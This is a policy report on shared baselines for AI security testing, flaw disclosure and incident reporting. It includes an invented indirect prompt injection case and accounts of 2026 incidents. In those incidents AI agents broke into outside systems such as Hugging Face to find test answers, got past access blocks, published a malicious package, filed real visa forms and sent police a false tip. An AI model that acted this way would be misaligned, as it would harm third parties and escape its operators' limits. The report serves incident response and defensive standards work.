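# Shared baselines for testing AI security, disclosing flaws and reporting incidents

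## What would a shared baseline for AI security have to cover?

A shared baseline for AI security is a minimum set of practices that many organisations accept and that others can check them against. It would cover testing AI systems before and after release, telling the right people about flaws, and reporting incidents when something goes wrong. Software companies have had common customs for handling flaws for decades. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities since 1988, according to its *CVD Guide*. AI has no equivalent that everyone follows. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that their forms were inconsistent with one another and that the data often stayed with whoever received it.

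The gap became a political matter in 2026, when AI agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools) from OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside computers without permission. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government website. The White House's AI task force then told developers to disclose such incidents immediately, but only some days later assigned an official to design a process for doing so (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

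### One leak, three tasks

An invented case shows how the tasks differ. An accountancy firm buys an AI assistant that reads staff email and client files and answers questions about them. The company that sells the assistant built it on a larger developer's language model. An outsider emails the firm an instruction, hidden in white text on a white background, to copy a client's tax records to a web address. When an employee asks the assistant to summarise the morning's email, it follows the instruction and sends the records. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The attacker steers the AI system by planting instructions in material it will read, without needing to log in to it.

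A baseline would first have to cover testing. Before release, the assistant's vendor could have hired a red team, people who attack a system as an adversary would, to send booby-trapped emails to a trial account and watch what data left it. A baseline would set out which attacks such a team must try and what it must record. A pass does not stay valid for long, because the firm may later connect the assistant to a payment tool, or the developer may replace the underlying model. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents assemble tools and data while they run, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing. Some testing therefore has to happen after release, and part of it falls to the deployer, the organisation that uses someone else's AI system in its own work.

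If an honest researcher finds the weakness before the outsider does, she may need to tell several companies. The assistant's vendor can strip hidden text from emails, and the model's developer can train the model to resist it. Other companies may have the same problem without knowing it. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* warns that a flaw in one model could recur in dozens of products built on the same technology. More than once, researchers who had found a flaw of this sort asked Longpre and colleagues where to send it. The answer was often several places, each with its own form.

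If the outsider exploits the flaw first, the third task, reporting, begins. The firm has to tell its client and perhaps a regulator, the vendor needs the firm's logs to find the cause, and other firms with the same assistant need a warning. Definitions of reporting differ in how much of this they include. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body of leading AI developers, uses the term only for formal notice to a government authority, after a qualifying event and within a set time. FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) classes a warning to peers as information sharing and stopping the leak as incident response. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, uses a broader definition. Its reporting stage consists of coordinating with affected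 parties, notifying government and informing the public. A baseline needs the broader definition, because notifying a government authority does little to protect the next firm the attacker targets.

The "super intelligence" in that title means AI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced, and US agencies' documents have since tended to say "SI". AI developers usually keep "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond the human, so the usage can mislead: an "SI agent" in a federal document is an ordinary AI agent. Some agencies were still writing "AI" in December, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Existing legal definitions stay as they were for now, notes Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*

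### Flaws, near misses and incidents

Five words recur in every discussion of these tasks.

| Word | Meaning | In the accountancy firm |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | A condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows someone or something to violate a safety, security or use policy | The assistant obeys instructions that it finds in emails |
| Vulnerability | A flaw that an attacker could exploit | The same weakness, since any outsider can send an email |
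| Hazard | Conditions that may lead to an incident | The assistant sometimes attaches the wrong client's file, with nobody attacking |
| Near miss | An event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one | The assistant tries to send the records and a filter stops it |
| Incident | An event that has caused harm, loss or a policy violation | The records reach the outsider |

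Longpre and colleagues give "hazard" and "vulnerability" the same definition, a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers say "hazard" and security professionals say "vulnerability", which usually also implies that somebody could exploit the conditions on purpose. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the rulebook for numbering publicly known software flaws, makes this assumption explicit and advises against counting anything without a security impact as a vulnerability. So a chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of medicine to a patient who asks in good faith has a flaw, but not a vulnerability in this sense.

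The term "flaw" is an attempt to serve both camps. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed extending software security's disclosure practices to AI's failings in general. Longpre and colleagues use a definition of "flaw" that repeats part of the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability almost word for word, but replaces "security policy" with wording that also covers safety and other undesirable effects.

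Definitions also differ on what separates a near miss from an incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose definitions many AI laws and databases borrow, counts an event as an AI incident when harm has occurred. Under US federal law, an event is a cybersecurity incident once it "actually or imminently jeopardizes" a system or its information. The firm's security team could therefore log the email that the filter stopped as an incident, while a safety engineer using the OECD's definition would log a near miss, or nothing. Two organisations could honestly report the same events and arrive at very different totals, so a baseline has to set the threshold before anyone compares numbers.

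### Security, safety and the agent in between

The two vocabularies reflect two directions of protection. Pustozerova and colleagues describe security as protecting the AI system from malicious outsiders, and safety as protecting outsiders from the AI system. *When it comes to AI incidents*, a commentary published on the OECD's AI policy website, sorts real cases by this distinction. In one accident, a British traffic camera read the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and officials fined an unrelated person. In one attack, somebody allegedly fed fraudulent prompts to an AI trading agent through its dashboard and got it to transfer 55.5 units of the cryptocurrency ether.

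The same weakness can cause harm by accident or be exploited deliberately. If a camera system fails to recognise people with certain facial features as human, it may harm those people, and investigators need to know who was harmed and how. If a burglar alters their face to exploit that failure and get past a home security camera, investigators also need to know how easily others could copy the trick, how many people know it, and which other products contain the same components.

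The answers also affect when to make a flaw public. *When it comes to AI incidents* describes the custom in security: defenders can discuss a weakness openly once attackers widely know of it, but while few people know, they tend to keep it secret until a fix is ready. A safety hazard often involves no attacker, so there is less reason to wait. The commentary also warns against the opposite error, in which security staff demand details of an attack from someone reporting an injury by a robot. It suggests collecting a common core of information, with extra fields for security cases, which seems sensible for a baseline too.

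A rogue agent fits neither side well. Suppose nobody attacks the accountancy firm. A partner asks the assistant to collect some missing invoices, and the assistant finds a supplier's password in an old email, uses it to log in to the supplier's server and takes the invoices. The supplier has suffered a break-in, but there is no human intruder to identify and nobody has compromised the assistant, so a security report that assumes an attacker and a victim would be incomplete.

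American officials have been adjusting their categories to fit such cases. In May 2026 Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, slides for a workshop at the US standards agency NIST, proposed two kinds of incident. In "AI under attack" the AI system is the object, and in "misuse or malfunction" it is the subject. Their examples of malfunction included invented facts and flattery that feeds a user's delusions, but no case of an agent entering a stranger's computer unasked. At the same workshop Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, listed the parts AI can play in an incident as victim, deceiver or force multiplier for someone else, none of which covers an agent acting on its own account.

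By October NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had a separate term, "control incident", for significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and in breach of its operator's limits. They explain that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. The raid on the supplier's server is both kinds of incident, while an unauthorised bank transfer might be only a control incident. A baseline that covered only attacks on AI systems would miss both the raid and the transfer.

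### What each party knows and wants

No one party has all the information about the leak. The model's developer knows how the model changed between versions but not how the accountancy firm set up the assistant. The assistant's vendor knows its own filters and tools. The firm, as deployer, has the logs and knows whose records leaked, but can rarely fix the product. The researcher knows how to reproduce the leak. The client has the most to lose but may not know about the leak until someone tells them.

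The people involved also want different things from reports. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations in the summer of 2025. People who file reports wanted a short form, while people who receive them wanted enough detail to sort the urgent from the trivial. Developers explained that "Claude leaked a file" is of little use to them without the model version, how the user reached the model, and the user's location, which determines the applicable law. Companies also worry about the consequences of reporting. FMF warns against information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger legal reporting duties, and against deadlines too short for a thorough analysis. FMF represents the firms that would have those duties. A regulator has reason to want reports sooner, because it often learns of an incident only through them.

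Platforms sit between finders and vendors. Some, such as Hugging Face, host models for others to download. Others, such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for valid reports. A platform may be the first to notice that one flaw affects many customers, though separate contracts bind it to each of them. Coordinators such as CERT/CC put finders in touch with vendors. They have no product to defend, and their usefulness to both sides depends on a reputation for discretion. Standards bodies see few incidents first-hand, and they want a text that enough countries and companies will accept.

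One organisation can hold several of these roles. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is for leading AI companies that now find flaws in other people's software faster than the existing process can handle them. Such a company wants other vendors to respond quickly to the flaws it reports, but wants time to deal with flaws in its own products. The parties also have not settled who is responsible for what. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on the findings of the May workshop, lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters still to be clarified.

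### CVE numbers and coordinated disclosure

Two customs from software security recur in this report, and the first is numbering flaws. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, a voluntary international effort, gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier and a public record, so that everyone knows they are discussing the same one. The catalogue already includes flaws in AI products, such as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which put an AI agent's data at risk. Authorised organisations assign the identifiers, and many of them are vendors numbering flaws in their own products. According to CERT/CC's *What is CVE?*, someone who finds a flaw can go to the vendor or to MITRE, the non-profit organisation that acts as the programme's secretariat, and can ask CERT/CC for help if the vendor does not answer.

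The other custom is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder privately tells the vendor about the flaw in enough detail to reproduce it. The two agree to keep the flaw secret while the vendor prepares a fix, a period known as an embargo, and then publish on a date that suits both. The CVE Program lists these steps as common elements of a disclosure policy but does not require anyone to adopt a particular policy. US agencies and their counterparts in Japan and the Netherlands have encouraged the practice by issuing advice on running such programmes, according to CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*. Coordinated disclosure works most easily when one vendor owns the faulty product. In the accountancy case two vendors share it, and there may be dozens more whom the researcher cannot name.

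### Specifications, standards, guidance and law

A baseline could take several legal forms, and people often call all of them "standards". A recognised body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), publishes a formal standard after its national members have commented and voted on it. A technical specification, such as ISO/IEC TS 8200 on keeping AI systems controllable from outside, comes from the same kind of body but needs less agreement, often because the field is still changing. Neither is binding until a contract or a law requires it. Guidance, such as the ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October, is advice that companies can ignore without breaking any rule.

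Some rules bind only those who sign up. Becoming a CVE numbering authority is voluntary, but an organisation that becomes one must follow the programme's rules, and the board can revoke its status for serious or repeated failure to do so.

Laws bind even people who never agreed to them, but legislators often state a duty in general terms and leave the details to another kind of document. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how they can do it.

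## What happened in 2026 when each organisation set its own rules?

Between July and October 2026, the public learned of a series of cases in which AI agents had left their test environments, or strayed from a research task, and acted on other people's computers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had such cases. No common rule governed what they did next, so each company decided whom to tell, how and when. The time between an agent's action and the affected organisation being told ranged from nine days to at least six months. A later section covers whether the law required any of these reports.

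### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

On 16 July the model-hosting platform Hugging Face announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but it did not know whose agent it was. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible.

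OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, could hack. The agents broke into Hugging Face because they expected to find the answers to the test there. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 production "workers" (the parts of Hugging Face's system that serve datasets), took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) also lists one database and five customer datasets that appeared to relate to test material.

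The agents reached the internet on 8 July and compromised the production system between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July, after learning of Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attacker had touched OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd behaviour by agents inside its own network, which had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. While investigating that alert on 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face, which had been investigating the same incident separately, had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack and had found the name of an OpenAI server.

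OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but Hugging Face discovered the breach of its own systems and disclosed it publicly three days before OpenAI's alert.

There had been earlier warnings. Around 26 May an internal team at OpenAI saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July another alert led responders to an internal server where agents had gained administrator-level control. OpenAI took the server offline, reported the flaw in its software to the maker, JFrog, on 6 July, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

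Three investigations produced reports. Hugging Face published a 23-page report in late July, to which OpenAI contributed (Fortune, 2026). Dubach notes that Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 agent actions from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI's technical report followed in August, as did the report of an outside inquiry. For that inquiry, two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents that were meant to stay isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 had taken part in the attack.

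METR and Redwood concentrated on 7 to 13 July, according to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They did not investigate earlier incidents during training or the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Most of what outsiders know about the warnings that OpenAI missed therefore comes from OpenAI.

### Anthropic searches its records

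On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts of its own hacking tests. The same day it found signs that its model Claude may have reached the internet, and it stopped all such tests, as Anthropic reported on 30 July. Anthropic found three incidents in the review, the earliest from April.

In the most serious of three incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, Claude got into a real company's database, which held several hundred rows of live data. In another, it published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code, and 15 real systems ran the package before it was removed. maxrave.dev's *Anthropic says Claude reached real systems during three cybersecurity evaluation incidents* reports that Anthropic told its testing partner and the affected organisations on 27 July.

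The review had missed a batch of transcripts. Anthropic's staff noticed the gap in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September, along with a much wider search. Staff first scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The search found the same four incidents.

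### Google and the Australian government, September

On 18 September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered the protected systems of three real companies during a security test in May. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI security, ran the test, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Gemini had mistakenly treated the companies as authorised targets. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm's engineers had made up a company name for the exercise without noticing that it matched a real internet domain.

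Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that Google had "ensured the three entities were made aware", but Xinhua's report gives no date. Google reported no damage and did not regard the episode as misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Sabin (2026) noted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had been one of the few AI labs yet to disclose a security lapse.

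On 24 September the Australian government revealed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on its Medicare statistics portal, a website with figures on the country's public health programmes. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's handling of the matter. According to the AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* page, the incident happened on 18 June, and the agent got past repeated blocks while researching public spending on medicine.

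OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agent accessed a Medicare portal, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Albanese said it had also written files to an internal server, a claim that forensic investigators were still examining. Neither side had evidence that the agent had reached personal records. OpenAI may not be responsible for the entire wait before the public found out, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) cites emails and texts that show delays in Canberra.

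Outsiders were also finding traces of agents. The day before Australia's announcement, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) published *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, with evidence of three attempts to hack public data providers. One attempt, on 20 and 21 June, targeted the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. They traced agent activity back to at least 6 March and linked some of it to agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI.

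### Visa forms, a police tip and Epoch's website

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, described a set of milder cases. For example, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and had worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It did not name the affected organisations, partly at their request, but some were federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic had notified each agency and briefed the White House.

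The names of the organisations involved soon became public. The State Department had received 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August, and had processed none of them when Anthropic's reviewers found them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Philadelphia's police announced that they had received a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The model had written on the tip form, "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The tip arrived on 18 July, and Anthropic took more than two months to discover it, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The tip does not seem to have diverted police resources.

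In another October case, the affected organisation published the account. During an evaluation of how well a model keeps to its developer's intentions, agents run by Trajectory Labs probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. According to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, there were three such events, and the agents accessed no private data. Epoch has also proposed rules for evaluators.

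### How long it took to tell anyone

The first table lists the cases in the order in which they became public. A dash marks information that is not established.

| Agents and target | What they reached or did | Who found it | Occurred | Detected | Affected party told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Production system, credentials, private code | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 11–13 July | By 16 July (Hugging Face); 19 July (OpenAI) | 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) |
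| Anthropic, first three incidents | A company's database; 15 systems that ran a malicious package | Anthropic | From April | 23 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | – | Anthropic | January | August | – | 9 September |
| Google, three companies | Protected systems | – | May | – | – | 18 September |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | Health statistics, internal file names | – | 18 June | – | About 10 September | 24 September |
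| Anthropic, State Department | 20 visa applications | Anthropic | May and August | – | Early October | 9 October |
| Anthropic, Philadelphia police | A false tip | Anthropic | 18 July | After 18 September | By 9 October | 9 October |
| Trajectory Labs, Epoch AI | Website probed, staff impersonated | – | October | – | – | – |

The second table converts the dates into delays in days. Where only the month is known, it gives a range from the shortest possible delay to the longest. The Hugging Face figures follow OpenAI's side of the case, and the figures for Anthropic's first three incidents refer to the earliest one. Epoch's case has no row because only its month is known.

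| Case | Occurrence to detection | Detection to notice | Occurrence to notice | Occurrence to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | 84–113 | 4 | 88–117 | 91–120 |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | 182–242 | – | At least 182 | 221–251 |
| Google, three companies | – | – | – | 110–140 |
| Medicare portal | – | – | 84 | 98 |
| First visa application | – | – | At least 123 | 131–161 |
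| Police tip | More than 62 | Less than 21 | At most 83 | 83 |

Where the dates show when the developer noticed the problem, most of the delay came before then. Anthropic was unaware for roughly three months, then took four days to tell the organisations in its first report. The Medicare case may be different, but without a detection date it is unclear whether OpenAI was slow to notice the problem or to disclose it.

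### How many incidents were there?

In September Axios reported tens of thousands of incidents. It is unclear what was counted as an incident, and the figure does not show that there were tens of thousands of break-ins. Anthropic found four break-ins in its 481 million transcripts, and Google confirmed intrusions into three companies. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens more incidents, across all the major AI companies, in which agents acted against the intentions of their developers or users.

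Counting smaller units can easily produce totals in the tens of thousands. Cable and colleagues counted about 30,000 scans of web pages that agents may have requested between November 2025 and September 2026, but only three attempted hacks. An organisation could record the Hugging Face breach as one incident, 700 participating agents, 17,600 actions or more than 70,000 messages. A baseline would also have to specify which unit to count.

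### Whom to tell, through which channel, and from when

The Hugging Face breach shows how many people may need to be told about an incident. Besides Hugging Face and JFrog, it involved four other services, and OpenAI found that its agents had used leaked credentials to enter an account on each of the four. OpenAI promised to notify the services' owners. The account holders also had reason to want a warning, and someone had to decide whether OpenAI or the service should give it.

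The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) faced a similar choice when agents it was testing acted maliciously on GitHub, a platform for sharing code. AISI told GitHub before publishing its account, and the two worked together to notify the users whom the model had interacted with. A baseline could reasonably follow this pattern, since the platform knows how to reach its users and the tester knows what the agent did. Tests run by contractors also need a rule for who notifies those affected. Google and Irregular both said that the three companies had been informed, but a baseline would specify in advance which of the two had to inform them.

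Having an established way to report a problem also mattered. OpenAI's responders reported the flaw in JFrog's software within about a day of finding it, and software security has long had a custom for such reports. There is no equivalent for a developer whose agent may have broken into a stranger's system. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face after the breach with an enquiry as a customer. The connection emerged three days later, when the two companies compared credentials and server names. A security contact at each organisation and an agreed list of technical details to exchange might have led them to make that comparison sooner, although on 17 July OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents.

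Governments lacked a channel for receiving reports too. In October, the White House demanded immediate disclosure, which was "not optional" according to Cross (2026) in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, but no process for receiving the reports existed yet.

The starting point for a reporting deadline is harder to settle. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, the same day it connected its agents to the breach. That was one day after the alert that led it to the connection, nine days after the agents got into the production system, 15 days after responders found that agents had taken over an internal server, and 55 days after an internal team first saw agents on the internet without permission. Under a hypothetical three-day deadline, OpenAI would have been on time if the deadline were counted from either of the first two events, and late if it were counted from any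 of the other three.

There is a case for counting from May, before the production breach, because by 26 May agents had already used leaked credentials of Hugging Face users to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July breach. A baseline that covered near misses, or any unauthorised use of an outsider's account, could still have required a message to Hugging Face six weeks before the serious damage.

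A reporting deadline that runs from detection is fairer to developers, who cannot report what they do not know. It would have done little for the company whose database Claude entered, or for the Philadelphia police, because Anthropic learned of those events only when it later reviewed its records. A developer that never searched its transcripts would never miss such a deadline. The baseline would therefore also need a deadline for checking, after each test, whether the agents reached anything outside the test. METR has called for part of this, asking AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

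## What do existing standards require of AI security testing?

A standard can require an organisation to test an AI system, or it can specify the test itself. For the accountancy firm's email assistant, a duty to test might only require the vendor to assess the assistant's security before release. A specified test would list the attacks to try, the number of attempts, how to score each one and the passing result. It might call for 500 emails with hidden instructions, ten attempts with each, and a pass if client records leave the trial account in fewer than 1% of attempts. Two vendors could both meet the duty to test even if one spent an afternoon on it and the other spent a month. The firm could compare their results only if both had run the same test.

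By December 2026 Europe had a formal standard that required testing, while the main American documents on AI security were still drafts. Neither the standard nor the drafts specified a test with a defined method. Most such tests come from research groups, consortia and companies, and there is no agreed passing score.

### The European standard, EN 304 223

The formal standard closest to a baseline is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), written by the technical committee on securing AI at the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). The committee built on a British government code of practice and on guidelines from British and American cybersecurity agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. ETSI first published the text as a technical specification in April 2025 and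 adopted it as a European Standard on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standards.

That deadline applied to standards bodies, not companies. Estonia's catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under related directives or regulations, which suggests that following the standard is not yet a recognised way to comply with any EU law. Vendors, integrators and operators can still adopt it as a shared baseline, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*.

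The standard has 13 principles, which follow an AI system through design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Under them are 72 numbered provisions. In a provision, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Most duties fall on two groups: developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and system operators, who embed one in their own infrastructure or do so for a client. In the accountancy case the assistant's vendor is a developer and the firm is a system operator. The provisions that matter most for testing and for handling flaws are these:

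| Duty | Who has it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Test every model, application and system as part of a security assessment before releasing it | Developers | Shall |
| Test the system before deploying it, with the developer's support | System operators | Shall |
| Re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use | Both | Shall |
| Repeat the analysis of threats when a new setting or option creates security risks | Both | Shall |
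| Use independent security testers with relevant skills | Both | Should |
| Share test findings with system operators | Developers | Should |
| Test a major update as if it were a new model | Developers | Should |
| Publish a clear policy for receiving reports of vulnerabilities | Both | Shall |
| Provide security updates where possible | Developers | Shall |
| Tell system operators about threats that the developer cannot resolve | Developers | Shall |
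| Log system and user actions | System operators | Shall |
| Analyse the logs for breaches and unexpected behaviour | System operators | Should |

The difference between "shall" and "should" matters in practice. If the developer of the underlying language model releases a major update, ETSI only recommends that the developer test it again. The assistant's vendor must re-run evaluations if it intends to use the updated model, but it can choose which ones. An operator that logged everything but never read the logs would meet the logging requirement, even though Anthropic found its 2026 break-ins only by reading old transcripts.

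The provisions also leave the content of a test open. ETSI mentions indirect prompt injection in its introduction as one of the risks specific to AI, but none of the 72 provisions mentions it. Developers and operators must make systems able to withstand adversarial attacks in general. Their threat analysis should cover AI-specific attacks, such as data poisoning (planting malicious material in training data), model inversion (inferring sensitive training data from a model's outputs) and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data). A vendor could test for all three without ever sending the assistant an email that contains malicious instructions.

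The provisions also do not call for a test of whether an agent will act on computers it is not authorised to use, as happened at Hugging Face and on the Medicare portal. The closest provision requires granting an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems and assessing the risks of each. That would help with the accountancy assistant, whose vendor decides which mailboxes it can open, but it would have helped less at Hugging Face, where the agents took credentials that nobody had given them.

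Some of the ETSI standard's provisions are easy to check. An assessor can look for a vulnerability disclosure policy on the company's website, though ETSI sets no deadline for answering a report. Checking whether a system has "been tested as part of a security assessment process" is harder, because the assessor has to decide how much testing is enough. ETSI left that question to a companion document on evaluating AI systems against the standard, TS 104 216, which was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK. Another companion, TR 104 128, gives examples of how to put the provisions into practice.

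### NIST's profile, overlays and taxonomy

NIST has three relevant pieces of work, and two are unfinished. The first is *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, which Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) at NIST and MITRE published as a preliminary draft on 16 December. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a list of security outcomes that any organisation can use, to AI. NIST divides the subject into securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attackers who use AI.

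Comments on the draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three online working sessions in April and May. In November it was still reviewing comments, according to NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* (the project's new name). Even a final version would probably not specify tests, because the framework it is based on sets outcomes, such as identifying and recording the vulnerabilities in a system, and lets each organisation choose how to reach them.

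The overlays could become more exact about testing. NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies have to use, and an overlay selects and adapts controls for a particular kind of system. The control for penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break in, has blanks for how often to test and which systems to test, and each organisation fills them in. An overlay for AI agents could fill in those blanks for everyone and specify which attacks to try.

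NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes overlays for five uses: generative AI assistants, predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast), single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. By late October 2026, the agency had published a concept paper, from August 2025, and an annotated outline for predictive AI, in which NIST (2026) was still asking readers about its structure and level of detail. It had not yet published an outline for either kind of agent, although agents caused the break-ins of 2026.

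NIST's finished document, AI 100-2 (current edition 2025), is a taxonomy of attacks on AI. It sorts them by the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, and by the stage of the system's life when they happen. It also defines terms such as poisoning and indirect prompt injection, and describes defences and their limits. Testers can use it to find whole families of attack that a test plan has missed, but it doesn't require anyone to test for them.

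### ISO/IEC 27090

The international standard on security threats to AI systems, ISO/IEC 27090, also offers guidance that a company cannot pass or fail. ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published it on 14 October 2026, and a joint committee on information security wrote it. ISO/IEC (2026) says it aims to inform organisations about threats specific to AI. The publisher's abstract, reproduced in *ISO/IEC 27090*, says the guidance is meant to help organisations that develop or use AI understand, detect and mitigate these threats throughout a system's life. A company can read it to learn what could go wrong with its training data or models.

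ISO and the IEC also address AI testing in general. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a 2020 technical report, gives guidelines for testing AI-based systems but, like all technical reports, contains no requirements. A newer series, ISO/IEC 42119, is meant to include a part on red teaming.

### Names for attacks, and tools for trying them

The standards rely on two public catalogues for the details of attacks. MITRE ATLAS describes the techniques attackers use against AI systems and gives each an ID. Prompt injection is AML.T0051, and indirect prompt injection has a separate entry. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes ranked lists of the main risks, and prompt injection is first on its list for applications built on language models. OWASP also publishes a longer guide, the AI Exchange.

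An ATLAS number, unlike a CVE number, identifies a kind of attack, which might work on thousands of products. If two red teams report trying AML.T0051, a buyer knows that they attempted the same kind of attack, but not how much effort each made.

ETSI cites the OWASP AI Exchange under ten of its 13 principles and ATLAS under five, but it doesn't cite ATLAS under the principle on testing. All these references are optional reading, so a company can conform without trying any attack from either catalogue. A baseline could close this gap with little extra work by requiring testers to record which catalogued attacks they tried and which they left out.

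Free tools can automate much of the routine testing. Garak, which the chipmaker Nvidia maintains, sends a model many known attack prompts, checks the replies with automatic detectors and reports how often each attack worked. Microsoft's PyRIT is a toolkit for building attacks, including long conversations in which one AI model writes the attacker's messages and another scores the answers. NIST offers its own test platform, Dioptra. These tools make tests easier to repeat, but two teams that use the same tool with different settings, attack lists or detectors will get figures that cannot be compared.

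### Tests with a defined method

Several organisations have gone further and fixed all of those choices. MLCommons, a consortium that writes AI benchmarks, has a trial version of a test for jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to get past a model's safety rules. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* calls the test's main measure the "Resilience Gap", which is roughly how far a model's safety score falls when somebody attacks it. Despite the word "standard" in the title, the test did not go through a formal standards body.

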